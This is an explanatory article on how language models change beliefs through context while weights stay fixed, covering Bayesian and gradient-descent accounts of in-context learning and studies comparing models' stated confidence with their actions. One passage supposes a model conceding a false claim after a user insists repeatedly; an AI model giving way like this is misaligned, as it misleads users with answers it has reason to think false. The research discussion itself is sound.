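# Can a language model revise its beliefs and values without changing its weights?

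## What can change in a language model while its weights stay fixed

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn input into probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training, on examples of good answers and on scores for the model's own answers, turn the predictor into an assistant. The developer then usually freezes the weights and releases the model,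 so every user's conversation runs on the same weights.

A released model's behaviour still changes a good deal while its weights stay fixed. It can answer a question differently after a long argument, or after working through a problem in writing. Researchers disagree about whether such changes count as revised beliefs, and about whether values can change in the same way.

### One fixed function and a growing input

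All the text that a model reads before it produces its next word is its context, and the context window is the limit on how long that text can be. Write c for the context and y for what comes next. A trained model is then a single function, p(y | c), the probability of y given c, and the weights determine the function completely. As long as they stay fixed, a difference in behaviour can come from only two places: a different c, or a different random draw from the same probabilities. If someone puts one question to an assistant twice, in two fresh conversations, and gets two answers, that is the draw. If the answers lean one way over many repetitions before a debate and another way over many repetitions after it, that is c. (A company can also put retrained weights behind an unchanged product name, so anyone comparing a hosted assistant in March with the same assistant in June has to check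 the version.)

In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions that comes from the context alone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a change of belief in these terms. They ask a model a question x with nothing else in the context, then ask it again after context c has built up. The change of belief is the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the model's answer.

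Context grows by three routes. The most familiar is conversation, including any documents added to it. The model retains nothing between turns, so the software resends the transcript each time, along with any instructions, files and search results. At the twentieth turn, the model reads the previous nineteen. Geng and colleagues filled contexts with ten rounds of debate or persuasion between two assistants and, in other runs, with up to 80,000 words of political writing.

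External memory is text that software stores outside the model and copies into the context in a later session. A retrieved note is then part of c in the function p(y | c), like any other text in the context. External memory matters because whatever a conversation's context changed is otherwise lost when the conversation ends.

The remaining route is the scratchpad, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and then reads as part of its context. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes how each generated word joins the context from which the model produces the next word. The context can therefore change without user input or new observations of the outside world. The scratchpad also makes the effects of context and chance harder to separate, because a random draw early in the reasoning becomes part of the context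 c for everything after it.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context window. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about individual cases, such as how likely a certain player in the party game Werewolf was to be the hidden werewolf. They sampled several passages of reasoning for each case, then asked repeatedly for a probability from the end of each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage came before the answer. Yet answers given after one passage usually still helped to predict answers given after another, since the instances share whatever training put into the weights. Saying "the model believes X" is therefore incomplete, because nearly every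 instance shares some beliefs, while other beliefs are specific to one conversation.

### What a warranted revision looks like

To judge whether a change of belief is a good one, researchers need a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. A prior is a degree of belief before a piece of evidence, a posterior the degree of belief after it. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

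P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Evidence multiplies the odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be loaded so that it lands heads three times in four. A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable if the coin is loaded as it is if the coin is fair, and a tail is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as probable. Three heads and a tail, in any order, multiply the odds that the coin is loaded by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.69, which raises the probability from 50% to 63%.

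More often the bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, and Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, both take as a reference the uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

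This gives 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after a single head, 4/6 after three heads in four tosses, and 76/102, or 0.745, after 75 heads in 100 tosses. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real tosses.

The posterior after one toss serves as the prior for the next. After three heads in four tosses, a Bayesian's belief is equivalent to four heads and two tails, including one imaginary head and one imaginary tail from the original prior. If the fifth toss lands heads, the counts become five heads and two tails, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 5/7. Updating on all five tosses at once gives the same result, (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. A Bayesian can therefore discard the raw data and keep only the current belief without changing any later prediction.

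That current belief has both content, meaning what the observer predicts now, and evidential weight, meaning how many new observations the prediction is worth. A single prediction shows only the content. An observer who starts from fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails predicts 1/2 for the first toss, just as the observer with the uniform prior does. After ten real heads in a row, the observer with the uniform prior predicts 11/12, or 92%, while the other predicts 60/110, or 55%, because their initial belief had more evidential weight.

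In this picture, a language model's effective prior is the degrees of belief it brings, in a given context, to the next piece of evidence. Gupta and colleagues measured this prior in a nearly empty context. They gave several small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, fifty wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin toss and read off the probability of "heads". All the models leaned towards heads, some strongly, because training had put that lean into their weights. When the researchers then listed tosses of a biased coin in the context, the predictions moved towards the coin's actual rate. Each instance therefore had a different effective prior for the next toss than it would have had in an empty conversation, even though its weights had not changed.

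The model computes each prediction afresh from the whole of c and stores no running belief, so it is fair to object that it has not revised anything here. The objection makes no difference for a perfect Bayesian, which reaches the same answer whether it updates after each toss or all at once, but a language model is not guaranteed to do so. Samanta and colleagues gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (weights), the same tosses either in one prompt or one per turn of a conversation. The predictions differed visibly between the two formats, particularly for the smallest models. We therefore have to test whether a model meets the standard by observing its behaviour, and cannot infer it from the fact that the model computes probabilities.

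### Three ways to measure a belief

Everything so far assumes that one can find out what an instance believes. Experimenters do this in three ways.

The most direct measure is the next-word probability. Samanta and colleagues ask a model to predict the next coin flip, offer "heads" and "tails" as lettered options, and read the probability of each letter. They rotate the options because models favour some positions over others. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also shows a belief's content but not its evidential weight. Samanta and colleagues note that the probability of heads gives the average of a belief about the coin's bias, but not the spread around that average.

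Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for a stated estimate, such as "70%". This works with any model that can hold a conversation, but the numbers don't have to behave as probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with four options, where the confidences assigned to the options should sum to 100%. They summed to roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answers came from the user, and to roughly 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own.

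The third measure is a choice of action, such as a bet, a diagnosis, or a decision to look something up. It comes closest to what matters in practice but is the hardest to interpret, because an action depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an action also depends on the mechanism that turns beliefs and preferences into a choice, and gives cases in which this mechanism seems to be what fails. In three examples, the model gpt-oss-20b was moving through a maze drawn in text, correctly reported that a direction was blocked, and moved that way anyway.

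The three measures often disagree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 open models and found that the correlation on individual questions averaged only 0.135. Part of the reason is that models trained to follow instructions tend to put both numbers near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), Hu and Levy had already found in 2023 that a model's judgements about language differ from the probabilities it assigns, and that the gap grows as the question gets further from plain next-word prediction.

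The gap between a model's confidence and its actions can be wider still. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence about questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet at the market's odds. In every condition, each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time. A lack of betting skill does not explain this for the stronger models, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly on a fair coin. The betting prompt included the market price, which the earlier question did not, so the two answers came from different contexts. A sensible forecaster might well move towards the price on seeing it, but moving past it to the opposite side of the bet is harder to defend.

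Newer models' statements seem to match their actions better, at least in simpler decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two without assuming anything about a model's preferences. If a model's stated probability of illness reflects all its information about a patient, its choice of diagnosis should not improve a prediction made from that probability. The diagnosis did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. It cut the prediction error by only 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, against 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder later tested whether one hidden number per case could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. It largely could for the most capable of their nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, and a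 single stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. The stated probability was a much poorer guide for small models.

These results are compatible with those of Pal and colleagues, who tested an older generation of models and found that stronger models were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones. It is also easier for a model's confidence and behavior to agree in ranking than in level. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links stated confidence to a model's later choice between standing by its answer and replying "I don't know". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found models that had informative confidence but kept answering when the penalty for an error made abstaining the better choice. Both findings can hold if confidence ranks the questions correctly but the model still answers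 too many of them.

Findings about revision can depend on whether researchers measure what a model says or what it does. After debates staged by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When measured by actions, the rates were nearly equal, at 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### The questions that the evidence must answer

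It is easiest to establish whether the effective prior moves at all. It has moved if the model, with the same weights, answers the same question differently, and the difference exceeds the variation between random draws. Whether it moves as the evidence warrants is a stricter test, because a model can shift in the right direction by the wrong amount, or shift in response to text that carries no evidence. A change may also fade as more text accumulates within a conversation, and it can persist into the next conversation only if some of the text does. The last question is whether context can change a model's values, meaning how it ranks outcomes when its beliefs about the facts are held constant. A different choice is not enough to show this, since a new belief about the consequences could have produced the same choice.

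## Theory: context as evidence weighed against a fixed prior

A fixed function can update its predictions as evidence arrives, as a learner would. For example, the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) estimates the probability that a coin will land heads on the next toss, given k heads in n tosses. The rule stays the same, but its estimate changes with each toss because the tosses are its input. One influential theory of in-context learning treats a language model as the same sort of rule on a far larger scale. On this view, training fixes a prior over kinds of text, the context provides evidence about which kind it belongs to, and the model's prediction combines the two.

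### Training text as a mixture of concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how a document comes about. Something stays the same from sentence to sentence and shapes them all, such as the plan of an encyclopedia biography. They call this hidden factor a latent concept, written θ. In their model of the training data, a random process first draws a concept from a prior p(θ), then draws the whole document from p(text | θ). The training text as a whole is a mixture:

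p(text) = Σ p(θ) × p(text | θ), summed over all concepts θ

(They write an integral, which also allows a continuous range of concepts.)

A reader sees the text but not the concept, and has to infer it. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the model GPT-3 puts its highest probability on "Polish". On this theory, the two complete lines make a concept that links names to nationalities more probable than its rivals, and under that concept "Polish" is the likely next word. For a context c and next token y:

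p(y | c) = Σ p(θ | c) × p(y | θ, c)

Each concept implies a prediction, which counts in proportion to the concept's posterior probability. The network's weights determine p(θ) and the prediction each concept implies, so a longer context changes only the posterior, p(θ | c), which is the effective prior for whatever comes next.

### Why next-word training favours the Bayesian average

No line of the training code applies Bayes' rule. The rule enters through the way training scores a prediction. The usual score is the log loss, −log q(y | c), where q(y | c) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In a given context, the average log loss is the sum of two terms:

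H(p) + Σ p(y | c) × log[p(y | c) / q(y | c)]

H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities p(y | c). It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss when it outputs p(y | c) in every context that occurs. If the text is a mixture over concepts, p(y | c) is the posterior-weighted average above.

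Suppose half of the training documents list tosses of a fair coin and half list tosses of a loaded coin that lands heads three times in four. Of the documents that begin with a head, 60% come from the loaded coin, and 65% continue with another head (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65). A model that learns to match this frequency gives the Bayesian prediction, even if nothing inside it corresponds to two separate coins.

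The argument describes the best attainable predictor, and a real network approaches it only as far as its size, data and learning algorithm allow. The total loss weights each context by how often it occurs in training, so very rare contexts add almost nothing to it. A model could therefore reach nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from Bayesian in unusual contexts.

### How many examples it takes to overturn a prior

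Suppose a context lists film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and that one in a hundred such lists in the training text has its labels reversed. The prior odds of reversal are then 1 to 99. If each example in this list is three times as probable with reversed labels as with normal ones, each example triples those odds. The ratio is no higher because ordinary lists contain mistakes and ambiguous reviews.

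| Examples read | Odds that the labels are reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

Reversal becomes the more probable hypothesis at the fifth example. If the prior odds were 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 99, this would happen at the ninth example, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it. The strength of each example matters more. With the original odds but a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 3, reversal would not become more probable until the 49th example.

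A prior of zero behaves differently, since zero multiplied by any power of three is still zero. If the trained model assigns a concept zero probability, no amount of context can raise it. The theory therefore implies that, without weight changes, context can only redistribute belief among concepts to which the trained model already assigns some probability.

### The theorem and its conditions

A list of examples contains jumps that are rare in ordinary text. In a biography, the word "German" is usually followed by an occupation and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", which might start the next example in a list. A Bayesian reader would also treat these jumps as evidence, which could point to the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues set out to prove that inference can identify the right concept despite the jumps.

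They model each concept as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state moves at random from one step to the next and each state produces a token. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. A prompt consists of n independent examples, each k tokens long and ending in its answer, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. One concept, θ*, generates all the examples. The proof then needs several assumptions:

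- The model reproduces the training distribution exactly.
- θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the training text, and the prior covers the whole family.
- Only special hidden states produce the delimiter, and it is not much more likely under one concept than under another.
- Examples in the prompt begin roughly as text begins after a delimiter in training.
- Under θ*, every hidden state can follow every other and every token can occur, so the prompt is never impossible.

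The main condition is that θ* must be distinguishable from every rival concept θ:

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + KL₂(θ*‖θ) + … + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the average total evidence that the k tokens of one example give for θ* over the rival. The right side bounds how much the unnatural starts and delimiters can distort that evidence. When the left side is larger, the rival's likelihood relative to that of θ* shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, much as each film review cut the odds of ordinary labels to a third. As n grows without limit, only θ* still affects the prediction. The model's top answer is then the most probable answer under θ*, and no predictor can have a lower error rate.

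Longer examples add terms to the left side of the condition and leave the right side unchanged. The wording of the questions therefore helps to identify the concept, as does the pairing of questions with answers. Xie and colleagues show, under further assumptions, that even if some rival concept fails the condition, the extra error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, because a rival too similar to rule out also makes similar predictions.

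The theorem concerns only which answer is most probable after unlimited examples. It doesn't address whether a revision was the right size, for example whether a model that gives an answer 70% probability after three examples should have given it 60%.

### A test on artificial text

To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. They trained small networks on these documents, some of them transformers, the design behind today's language models, and others LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They then gave the networks prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Both designs were more accurate when the prompts had more examples and when the examples were longer.

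The researchers then altered the data. A transformer trained on only one concept did no better with more examples in its prompt. Another, trained on text with random transitions between tokens, also failed to learn from the prompt, so variety in the training data alone was not enough. In-context learning failed again when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, as the zero-prior limit predicts.

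The theory does not explain some other results. On one version of the data, with 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%, although both predicted held-out text equally well. LSTMs reached 96%. A theory about the training distribution cannot explain why two models that fit it equally well differ in accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is the gap in the log-loss argument. Prompts of this kind are rare in training, so how a model handles them barely affects its average loss.

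The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orderings of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same set. An observer who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order. In some settings, a few examples gave worse results than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially lowers accuracy.

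### Three meanings of revising a prior

People who say that context revises a model's prior can mean three different things, and the mixture theory treats them differently.

Revising a belief without changing the weights usually means conditioning on evidence. In the film-review case, five examples raise the probability that the labels are reversed from 1% to 71%, which becomes the effective prior for the sixth. The prior stored in the weights during training is still 1%, so a new conversation starts at 1%.

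A prior can also shift because it depends on a more general belief. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses 2007 work by Charles Kemp, Andrew Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which a learner sees several categories and infers how much a feature tends to vary within a category. The learner then uses that inference to form expectations about a new category.

Suppose, for example, that a mint is equally likely to make only fair coins or only trick coins, half of which always land heads and half always tails. If a coin's first toss is a head, its next toss has a 75% chance of being a head. Now suppose the observer has already tossed two other coins from the mint four times each, getting all heads with one and all tails with the other. Each result is eight times as probable if the mint makes trick coins, so the odds that it does are now 64 to 1. The predicted chance of a head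 on a third coin's first toss is still 50%, but a single head now raises the prediction for its next toss to 99%. The prior for a new coin still favors neither side, but it now carries much less weight against evidence from that coin.

In the whole hierarchy, the observer has simply conditioned on a fixed prior about mints, though someone who looked only at the third coin would say that the observer had acquired a new prior. A long context could likewise change how much a language model's predictions move in response to the next piece of evidence without changing what it predicts beforehand.

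The remaining meaning is admitting a hypothesis that had no prior at all. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20% in one that does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The chance of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for the careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, for the careless one. If she began with equal priors, the kitchen is now more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful. But a sensible inspector would start to wonder whether contaminated test strips were making every result positive.

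Bayes' rule cannot lead her to the contamination hypothesis, because it was not among her original hypotheses. Its probability was therefore zero, and conditioning never changes a probability of zero. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) states that, for a standard Bayesian, the probability of a hypothesis formulated later "is and will always remain 0". The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving probabilities of zero and one only to logical falsehoods and truths, a principle known as Cromwell's rule, but no one can list every possible hypothesis in advance.

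Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a catch-all hypothesis that stands for everything nobody has yet formulated. Its prior is above zero but has no definite value. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a probability, and scales down the older hypotheses, keeping the ratios between them the same. This is a second rule of revision alongside Bayes' rule, and it applies when no new observation has arrived. Suppose the inspector decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest split equally between the two kinds of kitchen. Leaving aside what remains in the catch-all, the five positive results she already has raise the probability of contamination to 98%, while carelessness is still over three million times as probable as care.

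Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a reasoner who follows such rules loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that predictions will converge on those of the true hypothesis once it is among those considered. The reasoner could keep adding false hypotheses, each tailored to fit the data so far. To prevent this, they give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence, by treating its past predictions as if they had been the reasoner's own. The inspector would then have to collect more evidence before her suspicion could gain any support. Both papers address how to absorb a new hypothesis, but not where one comes from.

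Under the mixture theory, the contamination hypothesis need not be new to a language model when a user types it into the context. Plenty of text describes people who distrust their instruments, so the suggestion can serve as further evidence for a concept that already had some probability. A hypothesis unlike anything in training is a harder case. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept may have separable parts, one for subject matter and one for operations such as copying or reordering. A model that had learned these operations in general could apply them to subject matter they had never appeared with. The combination would have had a positive prior all along, even though no training document contained it.

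### How far a trained network's prior reaches

Small-scale training studies can measure this reach because researchers know every task the network has seen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression, where a task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example gives the network eight input numbers and a target, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus random noise. After up to 16 examples, the network must predict targets for new inputs. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks and trained transformers only on those.

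Two ideal predictors served as yardsticks. One has a prior that covers only the M training tasks. It estimates w as an average of the known lists, in which list i counts in proportion to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that list i makes on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss, by the squared-error version of the log-loss argument. The other yardstick is ridge regression, whose prior covers every possible list of eight numbers, with lists close to zero more probable. It is the best predictor for tasks that the network has never seen.

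With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the predictor that knows only the training tasks, and they did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more data from the same tasks brought the transformers closer to the predictor that knows only those tasks, while above it more data brought them closer to ridge regression. Just above the threshold, they did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between known ones, where the predictor limited to training tasks failed.

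Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian, because the network did not settle on the Bayesian predictor for its own training tasks, even though that predictor has a lower training loss. It had in effect given probability to tasks that it had never met. This also puts the failure on unseen concepts in the experiment by Xie and colleagues in a different light. They trained on only five concepts, and a richer mixture might have produced a broader prior. (The thresholds for regression do not carry over to other kinds of data, however, and in regression itself the threshold rose with the number of inputs.)

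Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the label "non-Bayesian". They trained transformers on regression, classification and a game in which the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn from an urn. In the urn game, a memorising predictor uses only the urns that appeared in training. A generalising predictor counts the balls of each type in the context and adds one imaginary ball per type. With two types, it therefore gives a type that appeared k times in n draws a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). In all three settings, the networks behaved much like one predictor or the other, with a transition in between.

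Their explanation applies Bayes' rule to training as well as to context. Write η for the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising over generalising, after N steps of training on D tasks:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK^β is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted according to the odds. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the network generalises. That advantage grows with training, so a network trained on a moderate number of tasks later switches to memorising and loses its ability to handle new tasks. Training on more tasks increases the penalty for memorising and delays the switch.

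The researchers fitted only the three constants α, β and γ, and the equation then closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for combinations of N and D left out of the fit. For regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. These tests used sequences from the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how well the equation describes behaviour on new tasks.

The two studies disagree about what happens above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising as training went on. Raventós and colleagues had earlier trained a smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold did not move. But the later theory implies that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, so a fourfold extension may have been too short to show the drift. Under that theory, the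 time can also become practically infinite when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

In either case, training on a finite set of tasks does not confine a network to those tasks. But the new tasks in these experiments were linear, like the training tasks. The prior behind ridge regression includes every linear relation but no curved ones. Success on an unseen linear task shows that the prior extends across a family of tasks, but not whether context can take a network outside that family.

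### Prompts that the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes a prompt that lists independent examples of equal length, produced by one concept and separated by neutral delimiters. A debate with a user, a political essay or a note retrieved from external memory meets few of these conditions. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear even how to divide ordinary text into tasks, or how different the tasks that people set in a prompt are from those in training. The log-loss argument also leaves out the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The theorem therefore cannot show that a model revises its beliefs correctly in an ordinary conversation.

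Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that much of it holds without the theorem. If a model fits a mixture exactly, its prediction is the posterior-weighted average for every context with nonzero probability, however untidy. The assumptions about delimiters and hidden states are needed only to prove that the right concept eventually outweighs the others. Wurgaft and colleagues also argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. A network that generalises beyond its training tasks doesn't count as Bayesian if its prior has to match those tasks, but it does if its prior also favours simplicity.

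That reply makes the view harder to refute, because almost any behaviour can look Bayesian if the prior is chosen after seeing it. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by writing out both predictors in full and testing the equation on conditions they didn't use to fit it, but nobody can write out the corresponding prior for a commercial language model.

Even a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly might not form sound beliefs about the world, because a latent concept is a hypothesis about where the text comes from. Suppose a user insists ten times on a false claim, and in the training text people who face such insistence usually give in. The model will then raise the probability that the next reply concedes the point, which is correct as a prediction of the text but makes its answer more likely to be false.

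Some evidence for the Bayesian view comes from large pretrained models. Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin tosses that repeated a simple pattern, and asked whether a random process had produced them. As the sequences grew longer, the answer changed abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". The researchers take the abruptness as a sign that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis, rather than averaging over all of them as the mixture theory predicts. The abruptness is weak evidence for this, because averaging can also produce a steep change. Each toss that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, so eight tosses can raise its probability from 6% to 94%. Distinguishing selection from averaging requires comparing the model's probabilities with an exact posterior, as researchers have since done with pretrained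 models in simple settings such as coin tossing.

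## Theory: context that has the same effect as a weight change

The mixture theory describes what a good predictor should output, but not how a network computes it. A rival interpretation is that the network runs its own learning process while it reads. On this view, examples in the context act much like training examples, but they change temporary numbers inside the network instead of its weights. The network computes these numbers during the forward pass, when the input passes through its layers to produce probabilities for the next token.

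A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the context, and each layer updates these vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" and a "value" from each token it can draw on, then adds up the values, with larger contributions from those whose keys better match the query. The second stage, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately and begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights. Context can therefore influence a prediction only through attention.

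### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Take a learner with a single weight w, which predicts y as w × x and has N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) to learn from. With squared error as the loss and a step size of η, one step changes the weight by

Δw = (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) × xᵢ

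The prediction for a new input x then changes by

Δw × x = (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) × (xᵢ × x)

When a linear model takes one step of gradient descent, its prediction for a new input x changes in proportion to a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its current error, multiplied by a measure of how well its input xᵢ matches x. Attention computes a sum of the same form, with the error as the value, xᵢ as the key and x as the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity to construct weights that make one attention layer change a prediction by exactly as much as one step of gradient descent would. The construction requires linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns match scores into proportions adding up to 1.

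Suppose the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at x = 3. The weight w starts at 0, and the step size is 0.2. The first layer computes Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. It also subtracts the new w's prediction from each example's output, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 for the next layer. The second layer repeats the calculation on those errors, 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. Further layers would bring it closer to the correct answer of 6. The network does all this by updating the data, without storing w.

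Von Oswald and colleagues then trained linear-attention networks on regression problems with ten inputs to test whether training would produce this solution. A trained single layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs from a different range than the training inputs. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal network performs one step of a version of gradient descent in which the step size can vary by direction.

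In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) constructed transformer weights that implement gradient descent and ridge regression. They also trained transformers with softmax attention on regression problems. On noise-free data with eight inputs, the predictions of their 16-layer network closely matched those of least squares, the exact best fit, and matched a single step of gradient descent much less closely. With shallower networks or noisier data, other predictors were a better match, and the largest networks behaved like Bayesian estimators. The researchers also recovered the estimated regression weights from the activity of the later layers, although they describe this evidence as preliminary.

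The learning account and the Bayesian account can both be true of one network. In the example with two data points, the first step of gradient descent gave w = 1. A Bayesian who expects w to be near zero, and who takes the noise variance to be five times the variance of that prior, gets the same estimate, 10/(5 + 5) = 1. The second step gave 1.5, which matches the estimate of a Bayesian with a weaker prior, 10/(5 + 1.67) = 1.5. Stopping after a few steps therefore has the same effect here as a prior that favours small weights. With several inputs the match is no longer exact in general, but gradient descent can still approximate a posterior.

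### Whether pretrained models work this way

The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that showing that some transformer can carry out gradient descent does not show that language models do.

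Part of their case is that the language model LLaMA 7B has far fewer zeros in its key and query matrices than the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need. For a model that size, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries to be zero. This is weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and denser matrices can have the same products.

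Their argument from the order of the examples is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably. They varied more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same items, even with order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for the exact Bayesian theory, as the experiments by Xie and colleagues showed. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats order effects as ways in which real models depart from the Bayesian ideal.

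Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning directly. They either put one to eight examples in LLaMA's context or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, then compared the ten most probable next tokens. The two methods agreed less than two prompts containing the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight news items gave 42% accuracy. The model needed 512 items to reach 69%, which was comparable to its accuracy with a handful of examples in context.

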